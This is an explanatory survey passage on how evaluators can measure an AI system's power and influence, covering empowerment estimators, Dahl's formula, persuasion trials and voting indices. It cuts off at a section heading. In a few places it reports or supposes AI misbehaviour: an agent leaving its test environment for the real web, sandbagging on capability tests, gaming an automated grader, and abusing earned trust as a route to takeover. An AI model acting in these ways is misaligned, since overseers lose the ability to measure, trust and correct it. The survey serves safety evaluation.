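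Assuming that the agent acts perfectly also causes a measurement problem. You could buy the winning lottery ticket this afternoon, so the formula implies that you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues suggest replacing the perfect plan for each goal with the best plan the agent knows. In their example, there are five final states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one exact action among an astronomical number. With uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2. Its power rises to 3/4 once it knows how to reach the three easy states, and to 5/6 once it can reach all five, though nothing outside the agent has changed. This version seems more useful for AI systems, because a new model with the same permissions as its predecessor may be able to do far more with them.

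### Ranking positions without a number

Tarsney describes a position by the *lotteries* it offers. A lottery is a list of final outcomes with a probability for each, and the agent selects a lottery by adopting a strategy. Tarsney then asks which lottery an agent with randomly drawn goals would choose. He doesn't assume a particular distribution of goals, only that the distribution treats all outcomes alike, rules out no goals and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent to everything.

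A ranking of positions is *weakly* convergent if every random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower-ranked one. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position, and *absolutely* convergent if it does so with probability 1. Tarsney examines three main orderings and a variant:

| Ordering | Position A gives more power than B if... | Convergence |
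|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others besides | Strict |
| Interiority | A extends B's set of lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after a relabeling of B's outcomes | Weak only |
| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after a relabeling of B's outcomes | Strict |

As an example of inclusion, suppose position B allows contracts with suppliers 1 and 2, and position A allows contracts with suppliers 1, 2 and 3. If the agent likes supplier 3 best, which happens a third of the time, it chooses A. Otherwise the positions are equally good and it picks one at random, so overall it chooses A with probability 2/3.

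Interiority is more demanding. Suppose the agent gets the supplier it wants 50 percent of the time in B and 80 percent of the time in A, and in both cases the other two suppliers are equally likely the rest of the time. An agent with any preference among the suppliers would choose A. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power might increase an agent's power in this way, because they help with whatever it is trying to do.

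Permuted inclusion applies when the two positions lead to different outcomes, as most real alternatives do. But having more lotteries to choose from does not guarantee that an agent is more likely to want the position. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 in the upper lottery makes it identical to the first lower lottery, so the lower position includes a relabeled copy of the upper lottery and one more. Yet under the original labels, both lower lotteries differ from the upper one only by moving probability from outcome 1 to outcome 2, so an agent is equally likely to go up or down, depending on which of those two outcomes it prefers.

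Tarsney also proves that no ordering can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will choose. In an example with ten possible outcomes, an agent in the *veto* position can rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. An agent in the *boost* position can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/12, leaving each of the others at 1/12.

| Agent's goals | Value of the veto position | Value of the boost position |
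|---|---|---|
| One disaster worth 0, everything else worth 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| One prize worth 1, everything else worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Independent uniform rewards | 0.55 | 0.57 |

An agent that mainly wants to avoid a disaster prefers the veto, and an agent that wants a prize prefers the boost. Which position gives more power, in a sense that predicts behavior, therefore depends on the agent's goals. This is a problem for any single score, because a score always ranks the two positions, whatever the agent's goals. The ranking in the bottom row assumes uniform rewards, and the small gap comes entirely from that assumption.

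Near-absolute power is an exception. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty, so its set of lotteries includes every other set, and no other position could be better for any goal. Being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects most agents to be tempted by a good chance of such power, unless they already expect to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice too much in the attempt. If future AI systems instead operate among many competing powers, where gaining influence means taking risks and giving things up, his orderings would often leave positions unranked.

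### Is it trivial that power is useful?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues that if power is useful by definition, its usefulness is uninteresting, since free birthday candles are useful in the same sense. Gallow adds that if power means having more options, it isn't always useful, because more options take longer to consider and other people may resent you for having them. Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to an agent from what the agent will pursue.

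Tarsney accepts that his results about inclusion and interiority are elementary, but gives two reasons to care about them. First, they give some indication of how much an agent would sacrifice. In the interiority example, an agent that cares about only one supplier would accept any risk of getting nothing below 37.5 percent in order to raise its chance of success from 50 to 80 percent. Second, the results apply to more specific goals, such as survival and gaining information. An agent that survives can usually still do nothing, so survival preserves the outcomes that would have been possible after its death and adds others. Free information also removes no options, since the agent can ignore it.

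This answers the objection about triviality but not the one about whether an agent would pursue power, because the orderings do not show that an agent would make the sacrifices that this would actually require.

### Counting influence in bits

Another way to measure an agent's range is to leave goals out altogether. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed such a measure in 2005. They treat the world as a communication channel through which an agent sends messages to itself: it chooses some actions now and reads its sensors later. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the most information that the later reading could contain about the actions:

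Empowerment = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S*)

*A* is a sequence of *n* actions, *S* is the sensor reading after those actions, and *I* is their mutual information, the average number of bits of information the reading gives about the actions. The maximum is over every probability distribution *p*(*a*) the agent could use to choose its actions. An introduction with the same title, *Empowerment* (2013), describes empowerment as how much an agent can "reliably and perceptibly influence the world."

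If actions have predictable results, an agent's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results it can produce and tell apart. An agent with eight buttons has 3 bits of empowerment if each button produces a different reading, and 0 bits if they all do the same thing. An agent on a large open grid might be able to see its position and, at each step, stay put or move one square up, down, left or right. It can reach 5 squares in one step (2.32 bits) and 13 squares in two (3.70 bits). Empowerment is lower when results are unreliable. Two buttons with different results give 1 bit if they always work, about half a bit if each produces the other's result 11 percent of the time, and 0 bits if the result is random whichever button is pressed.

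An agent's empowerment depends on its sensors as much as its actions. Klyubin and colleagues point out that making a particular neuron fire does not add to your empowerment if you never perceive any effect, even if a neurosurgeon can see it fire. This is reasonable for a robot learning to control its body but a poor fit for safety evaluations, because an AI agent might do great damage that it never observes. An evaluator could instead use an outside observer's readings, which would measure the agent's effect on whatever the observer chooses to record.

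Turner and colleagues raise a different problem with the choice of *n*. In one of their examples, the answer alternates forever between even and odd values of *n*. Because empowerment depends only on the final reading, it can also be the same for an agent that controls only where it ends up and one that independently controls what happens on the way there. An agent can also have high empowerment without being able to reliably achieve its goal. For example, if each of eight buttons sends the agent to a random state from its own separate set of a thousand, the agent has 3 bits of empowerment but at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching any particular state it wants.

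### Estimating influence from an agent's logs

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, apply this idea to agents that read and write text. They measure what they call effective empowerment, the average of

log₂ [*P*(future | situation, action) / *P*(future | situation)]

Suppose an agent opens a settings page half the time and a help page the other half, and each leads to a different future. Knowing which page it opened doubles the probability of the future that followed, so the action carries 1 bit of information about the future.

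For text, we cannot estimate these probabilities just by counting. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same situation, but a counting program treats them as different. The researchers' method, EELMA, works as follows:

1. It takes from the logs what the agent saw, what it did next and what it saw at a randomly chosen later step.
2. A language model converts each text into a short list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
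3. A neural network learns to pick out the real later text from among texts that come from other logs. It does so once with only the agent's situation to go on and once with the action as well.
4. EELMA subtracts one score from the other. If knowing the action makes the real future easier to recognize, the action probably influenced it. The average difference is the estimate.

Song and colleagues first tested this on two games in which they could calculate the correct values directly. GPT-4o-mini moved around a five-by-five grid containing boxes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with four disks on three rods and 81 possible arrangements. The rank correlation between the estimates and the correct values was 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 means that both rank the situations in the same order. In the grid, estimates were lowest where boxes shut the agent in, higher where it had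 an open route, and highest where it could push the boxes.

When another model paraphrased the descriptions, EELMA's typical error on the grid was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 for direct counting. EELMA was less robust in the Tower of Hanoi, where its estimates for paraphrased text averaged 0.025 bits in one comparison, although the correct value was about 0.3.

The researchers then tested more realistic tasks in WebArena, a set of imitation websites where agents do jobs such as finding a price. They scored task success so that slower successes counted for less. Across four models, all old by the standards of late 2026, the rank correlation between estimated empowerment and this score was 0.83 to 0.94 on three of the sites. There was no clear relationship on the shopping site, perhaps because the agents could navigate it but struggled to reason about prices. With all four sites pooled, the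 correlation fell to 0.39. That was still higher than the correlation for simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, but too weak for empowerment and task success to substitute for each other.

One exception was Qwen2.5-32B, which scored high on the imitation Reddit site partly because it left the test environment in 40 percent of its attempts, often for the real Reddit. Leaving added noise to the measure of task skill, but a safety evaluator would want to know about it. Another exception came from a customer service test with retail tasks, where every model failed at least 93 percent of the time and the smallest models scored highest. They invented invalid commands and received many different error messages, which EELMA counted as influence.

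In another experiment, the agent had to find a username and password before it could use a shop's administration pages. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when the agent typed valid credentials and −0.09 bits when it typed invalid ones. True mutual information cannot be negative, so the second figure reflects estimation error, and small differences between estimates deserve little weight. But the researchers had not labeled logging in as important for EELMA, which suggests that the method could flag moments when an agent gains a kind of access that nobody listed in advance. Logging in was part of the assigned task here, so such a flag would not by itself be evidence of power-seeking.

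### Influence used and influence held in reserve

The original definition of empowerment, from Klyubin and colleagues, takes the maximum over every way the agent could act, whereas EELMA, from Song and colleagues, uses the way the agent does act (its current policy). This matters a great deal for safety because an agent can score low on EELMA while having a dangerous action available that it rarely uses. An agent with eight working buttons always has 3 bits of empowerment under the original definition. If it always presses the same button, its effective empowerment, which EELMA estimates, is zero. If it presses that button 99 percent of the time and one other button the rest of the time, its effective empowerment is 0.08 bits, even if the other button deletes all of a firm's backups.

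In the experiments, removing the instruction to reason step by step cut effective empowerment on the grid from 0.19 to 0.01 bits, although the agent could still make all the same moves. A low estimate can therefore mean that the environment offers few options, that the agent is incompetent, or that it is holding back. An evaluator worried about takeover needs to tell these apart, and above all needs to know how much capacity the agent is holding back. In the small games, the researchers could calculate the theoretical maximum with a standard algorithm, and agents fell further below it as the games became harder. On a real website, nobody can calculate the maximum from logs alone, because logs do not record the results of actions the agent never took.

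### From small models to real agents

EELMA is the easiest of these measures to apply. It needs no list of goals, and on WebArena the extra computation added about 5 percent to the cost of collecting the logs. Turner's formula requires a complete map of states and the best plan for every goal, which is feasible for small models but not for an agent with internet access. For a rougher version of Turner's measure, the furniture maker could put its maintenance agent in a copy of the company's network, instruct it to pursue twenty varied goals, including deleting the backups, and record how often it succeeds. This would measure what the agent can do when instructed, although an agent that deliberately underperformed would look weaker than it is. Tarsney's orderings don't require assuming a distribution of goals, but they can rank only some pairs of positions.

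In principle, Turner's formula and the original form of empowerment reflect the danger of a sudden takeover better than a count of resources does, because they include what an agent could do but has not done. But neither reflects how much an outcome matters to people. The power to keep or destroy a firm's records and the power to choose between brown and white cardboard boxes each add 1 bit if each doubles the number of outcomes the agent can bring about. An evaluator can fix this by listing only important outcomes or giving them a wider spread of rewards, but must then decide which outcomes are important, much as someone adding up resources must choose weights.

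All of these measure power-to, so one agent's high score need not lower anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who defer to each other so readily that each has absolute power over the toppings. By the same reasoning, the AI advisor with no resources of its own scores high if the head of the company does everything it suggests. But to calculate that score, an evaluator has to know how the head would respond to advice the advisor has not yet given.

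## Measuring influence over other people's choices

To measure an AI adviser's power, an evaluator has to compare what people do after hearing its advice with what they would have done without it. Dahl built this comparison into his formula for the amount of A's power over B:

*M* = *p*₁ − *p*₂

Here *p*₁ is the probability that B acts in a certain way if A intervenes, and *p*₂ is the probability that B acts that way if A does not intervene. (*M* stands for *Macht*, German for power.) Dahl's example is a US president who appeals for higher taxes on national television. Suppose the Senate would vote for the increase with probability 0.4 after the appeal and 0.1 without it. The president's power over the Senate in this matter is then 0.4 − 0.1, or 0.3.

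The result is 1 if B always complies and would never have acted that way otherwise. It is 0 if A's intervention makes no difference, and negative if it backfires. Dahl's example of a negative result is a father whose son always goes swimming when asked to mow the lawn. The formula does not include A's intentions, so evaluators can apply it to an AI system without deciding whether the system has any.

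### A randomized trial of an AI adviser

Nobody can watch the same Senate vote on the same bill both with and without an appeal. A randomized trial gets around this problem by sorting people into groups by chance, so that on average the groups differ only in the advice they get. In a hypothetical trial, 800 purchasing managers from different firms read the same offers and choose between suppliers A and B:

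| Group (200 managers each) | Share choosing supplier A |
|---|---|
| No advice | 50% |
| AI recommends A | 70% |
| AI recommends B | 30% |
| Human consultant recommends A | 68% |

The AI's power depends on what its advice is compared with. It is 0.20 (0.70 − 0.50) compared with no advice, 0.40 compared with the opposite recommendation, and only 0.02 compared with the consultant's advice. The 0.40 is how far someone who controlled the adviser could shift the managers' choices. A firm that replaced its consultant with the AI would see little change in its purchases, but the consultant's influence would pass to the AI or to whoever runs it. All three figures have a margin of error of about 0.09, so this trial cannot show whether the AI is more persuasive than the consultant.

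Evaluators should work out the sample size beforehand. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people. Detecting a rise from 50 to 70 percent takes 91 people per group. A rise from 50 to 55 percent takes about 1,560, and a rise from 50 to 51 percent takes about 39,000. Asking each manager to make 20 decisions helps less than one might hope, because one person's decisions resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the evaluator needs 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9, times as many decisions as the formula gives.

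Counting how often people follow an AI's advice, without running the trial, can overstate the AI's influence. Dahl faced a similar problem when he and two colleagues ranked 34 senators by their influence on Senate votes between 1946 and 1954. They had no record of what senators did before each vote, so they used the votes themselves. A senator who had no influence but always guessed which side would win would have ranked first. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. In the same way, users might follow 95 percent of an AI assistant's recommendations because it tells them what they already want to hear, even if it has no power over their choices. In the trial above, chance decides what the AI recommends, so correctly guessing what users will choose does not raise its score.

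An average can also hide influence. If the AI's advice moves half the managers 30 points toward supplier A but annoys the other half, who move 30 points away, the average effect is zero. Someone who knew how each manager would react could still steer all of them.

### Riker's comparison of five definitions

Dahl's formula was one of several that social scientists proposed in the 1950s and early 1960s. In *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, the political scientist William Riker (1964) compared five of these formulas and found at least four different meanings of power. To show how much they differ, he imagined three people who have equal chances to influence an outcome and no way to influence each other. Three managers voting by secret ballot without discussion would be in roughly this position.

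| Definition | What counts as power | Result for the three people |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley and Shubik | The chance of casting the deciding vote | 1/3 each |
| March | The ability to narrow the range of outcomes | Equal, with no number |
| Dahl | A change in the probability of someone else's action | 0 |
| Cartwright | The greatest pressure A can put on B, minus B's resistance | 0 |
| Karlsson | The gap between the best and worst results A can give B | 0 |

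Riker traced the disagreement to two ideas of cause. One treats a cause as a recipe, such as heating iron to make it glow. Under definitions based on recipes, like Dahl's, nobody has power where nobody can manipulate anyone. The other treats a cause as the complete set of conditions that an outcome requires. Under definitions closer to this idea, somebody always has power, because some outcome always occurs and somebody's actions contribute to it. A person can gain one kind of power while losing the other. For example, someone who gains the ability to punish others may drive them to unite against him, and so lose control of the outcome.

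Riker first wanted to abandon the concept of power, but settled for asking researchers to state which idea of cause they are using. He preferred to define power by its effect on outcomes. An evaluator of AI will often need to measure both this and influence over other people's choices. If an AI system holds one of three votes on a committee and persuades nobody, a trial of its influence over the other members gives zero, although its vote may decide what the committee does.

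### Adversarial power

An idea much like Karlsson's has reappeared in research on teams of AI agents. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, wanted teams that would keep working if one member broke down or turned hostile. They defined agent *j*'s power over agent *i* as the damage *j* could do by turning against *i* for a single step:

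Power of *j* over *i* = *V*ᵢ(usual) − min over *a* of *V*ᵢ(*a*)

*V*ᵢ(usual) is the total reward *i* can expect if everyone keeps behaving as usual. *V*ᵢ(*a*) is the total *i* can expect if *j* takes action *a* now and then goes back to its usual behavior. The minimum picks out the action that is worst for *i*.

In one of Li and Dennis's examples, two agents each choose between three actions, labeled here as trust, defend and attack. If both trust, each gets 3 points. If *j* attacks while *i* trusts, *i* gets nothing, so *j*'s power over a trusting *i* is 3 − 0 = 3. If *i* defends, it gets 2 points whatever *j* does, so *j*'s power over it is zero. Li and Dennis train agents to maximize their reward minus λ times the power that others have over them. Trusting is then worth 3 − 3λ and defending is worth 2, so an agent prefers to defend when λ is above 1/3.

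They tested this in a simulated kitchen where one agent can fetch only onions and the other only tomatoes. Each soup needs three of the same ingredient. The agents can share a pot in the middle or use private pots farther away. They make the most soup, nine bowls, when one of them uses the shared pot, but the other can then ruin a soup by dropping in the wrong ingredient. With private pots they make eight bowls without that risk. In a second version, mixing ingredients causes an explosion and a loss of 100,000 points.

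Li and Dennis compared agents trained only to do the task with agents trained in two other ways. One method deducts a penalty for power at every step, and the other makes the partner occasionally sabotage the agent during training. The power figures below are totals over a whole run.

| Version | Training | Task reward | Power over each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Task only | 104.9 | 217 and 204 |
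| Ordinary | Occasional sabotage | 94.2 | 118 and 71 |
| Ordinary | Power penalty | 94.4 | 86 and 77 |
| Explosive | Task only | 104.7 | 139,950 and 242,364 |
| Explosive | Occasional sabotage | 105.0 | 297,351 and 78,370 |
| Explosive | Power penalty | 94.2 | 138 and 132 |

The penalty reduced the team's reward by about a tenth in both versions, and in the explosive one it cut power by a factor of about a thousand or more. Sabotage worked poorly there because it happened on only about one step in 10,000, too rarely for the agents to learn from it reliably.

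An agent can cause harm and still have no power in this sense. If every action open to *j* makes *i* lose 10 points, none is worse than the others, and the formula gives zero. Li and Dennis accept this result because the harm happens whatever *j* chooses. A second case is more worrying for safety evaluations. If *j* already attacks at every step, its usual behavior is its worst behavior, so its power is also zero. An evaluator who tracked this score over time would see it fall to zero just as the attack began. Karlsson's gap between the best and worst results would stay at 3 for as long as *i* kept trusting.

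Looking only one step ahead can also miss danger. Deleting a firm's backups doesn't harm the firm while the original records survive, so an agent that needs one step to delete the backups and another to delete the originals may appear harmless at the start. Li and Dennis leave longer attacks to future work. Their power penalty requires resetting a simulator to the same point to try different actions, which is possible in a toy kitchen or a copy of a computer network but not in a company full of people.

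*The Power in Communication* (Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi, 2024) adapts the formula to agents that send messages. It compares what the receiver can expect after the actual message with what it could expect after the most damaging one. This version also covers messages that are harmless individually but misleading in combination, a pattern that would matter for an AI adviser too.

### Power over what people want

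All these measures compare results for people whose goals stay fixed. In *Power* (2nd ed., 2005; first published 1974), the sociologist Steven Lukes argues that this leaves out the most effective kind of power, which is shaping what people want so that they consent and no conflict arises. He calls this the third dimension of power. The first is winning open disagreements, which Dahl studied in New Haven, and the second is keeping issues off the agenda, which Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added.

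The difficulty is that nobody then appears to resist. Lukes borrows the sociologist Charles Tilly's list of reasons why people might go along with an arrangement that hurts them. For example, they may get enough in return, expect to lose too much by resisting, resist in secret, or be unaware of their own interests. Lukes thinks that several of these are usually true at once. An observer who sees only compliance cannot tell which of these reasons apply, or whether people really agree.

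Suppose a manager starts using an AI adviser that favors a certain supplier. In the first month, she picks that supplier 70 percent of the time when the AI recommends it and 30 percent of the time when it makes no recommendation. Dahl's formula measures the AI's power as the difference, 0.40. A year later, she has come to prefer that supplier herself, and the figures are 90 and 85 percent. The formula now gives 0.05, as though the AI had lost most of its power. If similar managers who never used the AI still pick that supplier 30 percent of the time, a better estimate of its influence is 0.85 − 0.30, or 0.55, even when it makes no recommendation.

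So the formula can cover the third dimension if the evaluator chooses the right comparison group, although that group may be hard to find once most managers use AI advisers. Baldwin similarly argues in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that Dahl's general concept covered all three dimensions from the start, and that Dahl's critics were attacking the methods he used in New Haven. Dahl did make one important change in 1976, when he redefined influence in terms of A's preferences instead of A's actions. This made it easier to count people who comply before anyone asks. For example, a manager might never propose a supplier because she expects the AI to mark it down. A trial that only switched the recommendations on and off could miss her.

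The comparison with nonusers still does not show whether the AI has wronged the manager, since she may have learned that the supplier is better. In 1974, Lukes counted influence as power only if it went against a person's interests. He later called this a mistake, citing seat belt laws, teaching and parenting as counterexamples. Baldwin would keep interests out of the definition altogether, partly because they are hard to establish. For one of his cases, steelworkers in Gary, Indiana, who put up with polluted air, Lukes assumed that they could have had cleaner air without losing their jobs. If they could not, their silence might have been a considered choice.

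### Disempowerment in real conversations

For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere looked for distorted beliefs and inauthentic value judgments and actions in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from December 12 to 19, 2025. Because a transcript seldom reveals someone's real values, the researchers mostly rated the *potential* for disempowerment. A smaller Claude model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Anthropic gives these rates for the severe level:

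| Potential for | Example of a severe case | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | A user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | A user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Moderate or severe potential for harm appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software. Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, often acting on it, and in 0.018 percent they had done something that seemed to conflict with their values, such as sending a message the AI had drafted and then regretting it. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret something later may never tell the AI.

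These rates depend heavily on the automated rater. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but this is a weak check on a four-level scale, because a rater that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". In a separate test with invented conversations, the researchers found that their automated grader sometimes graded identical advice differently because one version added a phrase like "but you know best". A developer could improve its score by training a model to add such phrases.

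Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but it stayed high among those who had adopted false beliefs. Anthropic stresses that users generally asked for this kind of help and that Claude did not push it on them. These findings fit Lukes's worry that people may welcome influence that misleads them, and they mean that complaints and ratings are poor ways to detect such influence.

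The study does not estimate Dahl's *p*₂. Some users may have held their delusions before they talked to Claude, and nobody knows what they would have believed after a week without it. The researchers also found that disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated, but they could not tell whether the assistant, its users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

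### Telling persuasion from manipulation

Dahl's formula gives the same score to an adviser that points out a supplier's real safety problems and to one that invents them, if both change the same number of minds. Most people would call the first legitimate persuasion and the second manipulation, so an evaluator may want a further test to distinguish them.

Accuracy is not a sufficient measure because an adviser can mislead with true statements, for instance by mentioning every late delivery by one supplier and none by its rival. Asking people afterward whether they are glad of the advice has the same problem as the thumbs-up ratings. Asking whether people defer to the AI is not enough either. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of a doctor, whose expertise and control of prescriptions create the potential for disempowerment even if the doctor always acts as the patient would wish.

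A more promising test is whether the influence depends on good reasons. The evaluator could prepare cases in which one supplier is clearly better and have the AI argue for the better supplier in some and the worse one in others. If its arguments move managers 30 points toward the better supplier but only 5 points toward the worse one, the managers are evidently weighing the reasons. If the figures are 30 and 28, they are following the AI whichever supplier it recommends. An honest AI could get the second result as easily as a dishonest one, because the test measures how well the managers can resist bad advice. The test works only where the evaluator knows the right answer, which rules out many of the questions about relationships and values where the study of Claude found the highest rates.

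An AI's capacity to influence people matters more for takeover risk than whether its influence is legitimate. An AI that has earned complete trust by giving excellent advice is in a good position to abuse that trust later. A trial that records only the AI's ordinary advice would not measure this capacity for abuse, so evaluators should also instruct the AI to argue for a harmful choice in a made-up case. The AI might deliberately do badly on this test, as it might on other capability tests.

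### Small effects on many people

Trials of influence are practical for a single adviser and a specific decision over a few weeks, but they become expensive over the years in which people's wants might change. They represent fairly well the danger of an AI talking an important person into something, provided that the test cases resemble the real decision and the participants resemble the people who will make it. A trial on 800 purchasing managers is weak evidence of how a head of state would respond.

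Trials are weaker at detecting slight influence on a large population. Suppose 10 million voters use the same AI adviser, and the adviser raises support for one candidate from 50 to 51 percent. Its power over each voter is 0.01, which a trial with a few hundred people per group would almost certainly miss. But the candidate gains 100,000 votes, which could decide a close race but not a landslide.

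## Calculating how often a vote decides the outcome

A committee member's voting power depends on the voting rule and can be very different from their share of the votes.

Suppose three people own the furniture maker. Ana has 50 votes, Ben has 49 and Cleo has 1, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. Ben has no more power than Cleo, even though he has almost as many votes as Ana.

### Simple games and pivotal voters

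A simple game is a model of a yes-or-no decision that lists which groups of voters can pass a proposal. Game theorists call any group of voters a coalition, even if its members have never spoken to each other. A coalition is winning if the proposal passes when its members vote yes and everyone else votes no, and losing otherwise. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) gives three conditions for a sensible rule: a proposal passes if everyone votes yes, it fails if everyone votes no, and extra yes votes never make a passing proposal fail. The model does not treat abstaining as a separate option.

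Many simple games use a weighted voting rule. Each voter has a number of votes, called a weight, and a proposal passes if the yes votes reach a fixed quota. The owners' rule has three winning coalitions: Ana and Ben (99 votes), Ana and Cleo (51), and all three (100). Ben and Cleo together have 50, which is below the quota. A proposal therefore passes if Ana and at least one other owner vote yes.

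A voter is pivotal, or decisive, if changing their vote would change the outcome while everyone else's vote stayed the same.

### The Penrose–Banzhaf measure

Lionel Penrose proposed the first well-known measure of voting power in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented much of it in 1965. It is the probability that a voter is pivotal when all ways of splitting the other votes are equally likely:

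PB(*i*) = (number of losing coalitions that become winning when *i* joins) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

Here *n* is the number of voters, and 2ⁿ⁻¹ is the number of ways the others can vote. With three owners, there are four cases for Ana:

| Other yes voters | Votes without Ana | Votes with Ana | Is Ana pivotal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 50 | No |
| Cleo | 1 | 51 | Yes |
| Ben | 49 | 99 | Yes |
| Ben and Cleo | 50 | 100 | Yes |

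Ana's power is 3/4. Ben is pivotal only if Ana votes yes and Cleo votes no, so his power is 1/4. If Ana votes no, he cannot reach 51, and if Ana and Cleo both vote yes, they have 51 without him. Cleo is pivotal only if Ana votes yes and Ben votes no, so her power is also 1/4.

These numbers add up to more than 1 because several voters can be pivotal at once. Dividing each by their total, 5/4, gives shares of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, known as the Banzhaf index. Some researchers, including Kakimura and Terai (2025) in *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*, divide by 2ⁿ instead of 2ⁿ⁻¹, which would halve the owners' original figures to 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8.

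Penrose started from how often a voter ends up on the winning side. If all eight ways of voting are equally likely, Ana is on the winning side in seven, and Ben and Cleo in five each. A voter with no influence would still be on the winning side half the time, by luck. To correct for this, Penrose doubled the probability and subtracted 1, which gives 2 × 7/8 − 1 = 3/4 for Ana.

Felsenthal and Machover also describe the measure as a price. Suppose you will gain $1 million if a proposal passes and lose $1 million if it fails, and you know nothing about the owners' opinions. On average, control of Ana's vote would be worth $750,000 to you, and control of Ben's or Cleo's would be worth $250,000.

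### The Shapley–Shubik index

In 1954, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different calculation in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*. Imagine that voters join the yes side one at a time. The pivotal voter is the one who turns a losing coalition into a winning one:

SS(*i*) = (number of orderings in which *i* is pivotal) / *n*!

The number of possible orderings is *n*! = 1 × 2 × ... × *n*, which is six for the three owners.

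| Order of joining | Running total | Pivotal voter |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cleo | 50, **99**, 100 | Ben |
| Ana, Cleo, Ben | 50, **51**, 100 | Cleo |
| Ben, Ana, Cleo | 49, **99**, 100 | Ana |
| Ben, Cleo, Ana | 49, 50, **100** | Ana |
| Cleo, Ana, Ben | 1, **51**, 100 | Ana |
| Cleo, Ben, Ana | 1, 50, **100** | Ana |

Ana's share is 4/6, and Ben and Cleo have 1/6 each. These shares always add up to 1 because each ordering has exactly one pivotal voter.

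Small changes in votes can have large effects on both indices. If Ana sells one of her votes to Cleo, the weights become 49, 49 and 2. *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF* (Kurz, 2016) uses this example to show how misleading weights can be. Any two owners can now pass a proposal, so all three have a Penrose–Banzhaf measure of 1/2 and a Shapley–Shubik share of 1/3. Ben's Penrose–Banzhaf measure has doubled, although he still has 49 votes.

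A voter can also have all the power without having all the votes. *Swimming with Whales* (Zhang, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) studies communities that give people votes in proportion to the cryptocurrency they hold. In one example, five people hold 10, 90, 100, 200 and 600 units, and a proposal needs half the total to pass. The largest holder decides every outcome, so that person's measured power is 1 and everyone else's is 0. The researchers prove that no method of converting holdings into votes can guarantee power in proportion to holdings.

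### What the indices assume about voters

The Penrose–Banzhaf measure treats every vote as an independent coin toss. The Shapley–Shubik index treats every order in which members could come to support a proposal as equally likely, so a proposal is as likely to be supported by hardly anyone as by about half the committee.

Another way to get the Shapley–Shubik numbers is to suppose that every voter has the same probability *p* of voting yes to a given proposal, and that all values of *p* between 0 and 1 are equally likely. Some proposals are then popular with everyone and others with nobody. *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor*, by de Raaij, Duchin and colleagues, traces this method to work by Philip Straffin in 1977. Ana is pivotal unless both of the others vote no, so her probability of being pivotal is 1 − (1 − *p*)², which averages 2/3. Ben is pivotal only if Ana votes yes and Cleo votes no, which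 has a probability of *p*(1 − *p*) and averages 1/6.

The choice of assumption strongly affects the measured power of members of the United Nations Security Council, where a resolution needs all five permanent members and at least four of the other ten. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) reports that a permanent member has about 100 times the power of a nonpermanent one by the Shapley–Shubik index, but about 10 times by the Banzhaf index.

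| | Permanent member | Nonpermanent member |
|---|---|---|
| Penrose–Banzhaf measure | 0.052 | 0.0051 |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 0.196 | 0.0019 |

Straffin's version helps explain the gap. All five permanent members are likely to agree only on popular proposals, which usually get more than the four other votes they need, so no single nonpermanent member decides the outcome. With independent coin tosses, the permanent members' agreement is unrelated to how the others vote. Abe notes that critics of the Council have an incentive to cite the index that makes power look concentrated, and its supporters to cite the other. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing an index before they calculate anything.

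### Influence over a decision or a share of a prize

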